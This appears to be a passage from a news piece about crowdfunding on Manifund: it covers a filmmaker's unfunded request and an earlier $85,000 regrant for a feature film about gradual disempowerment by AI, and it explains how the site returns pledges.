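The amount was small compared with at least one earlier film grant on the site. Manifund lists an $85,000 grant from August 2025 to develop a feature film about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over more of its work. The money came from one of the site's regrantors, who choose where to give a budget entrusted to them.

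Manifund returns donors' pledges unless a project reaches its minimum goal and is approved. Early on, Shepherd's request had no bids, and she had raised no other money for the project. There is no public sign of whether she got the money.
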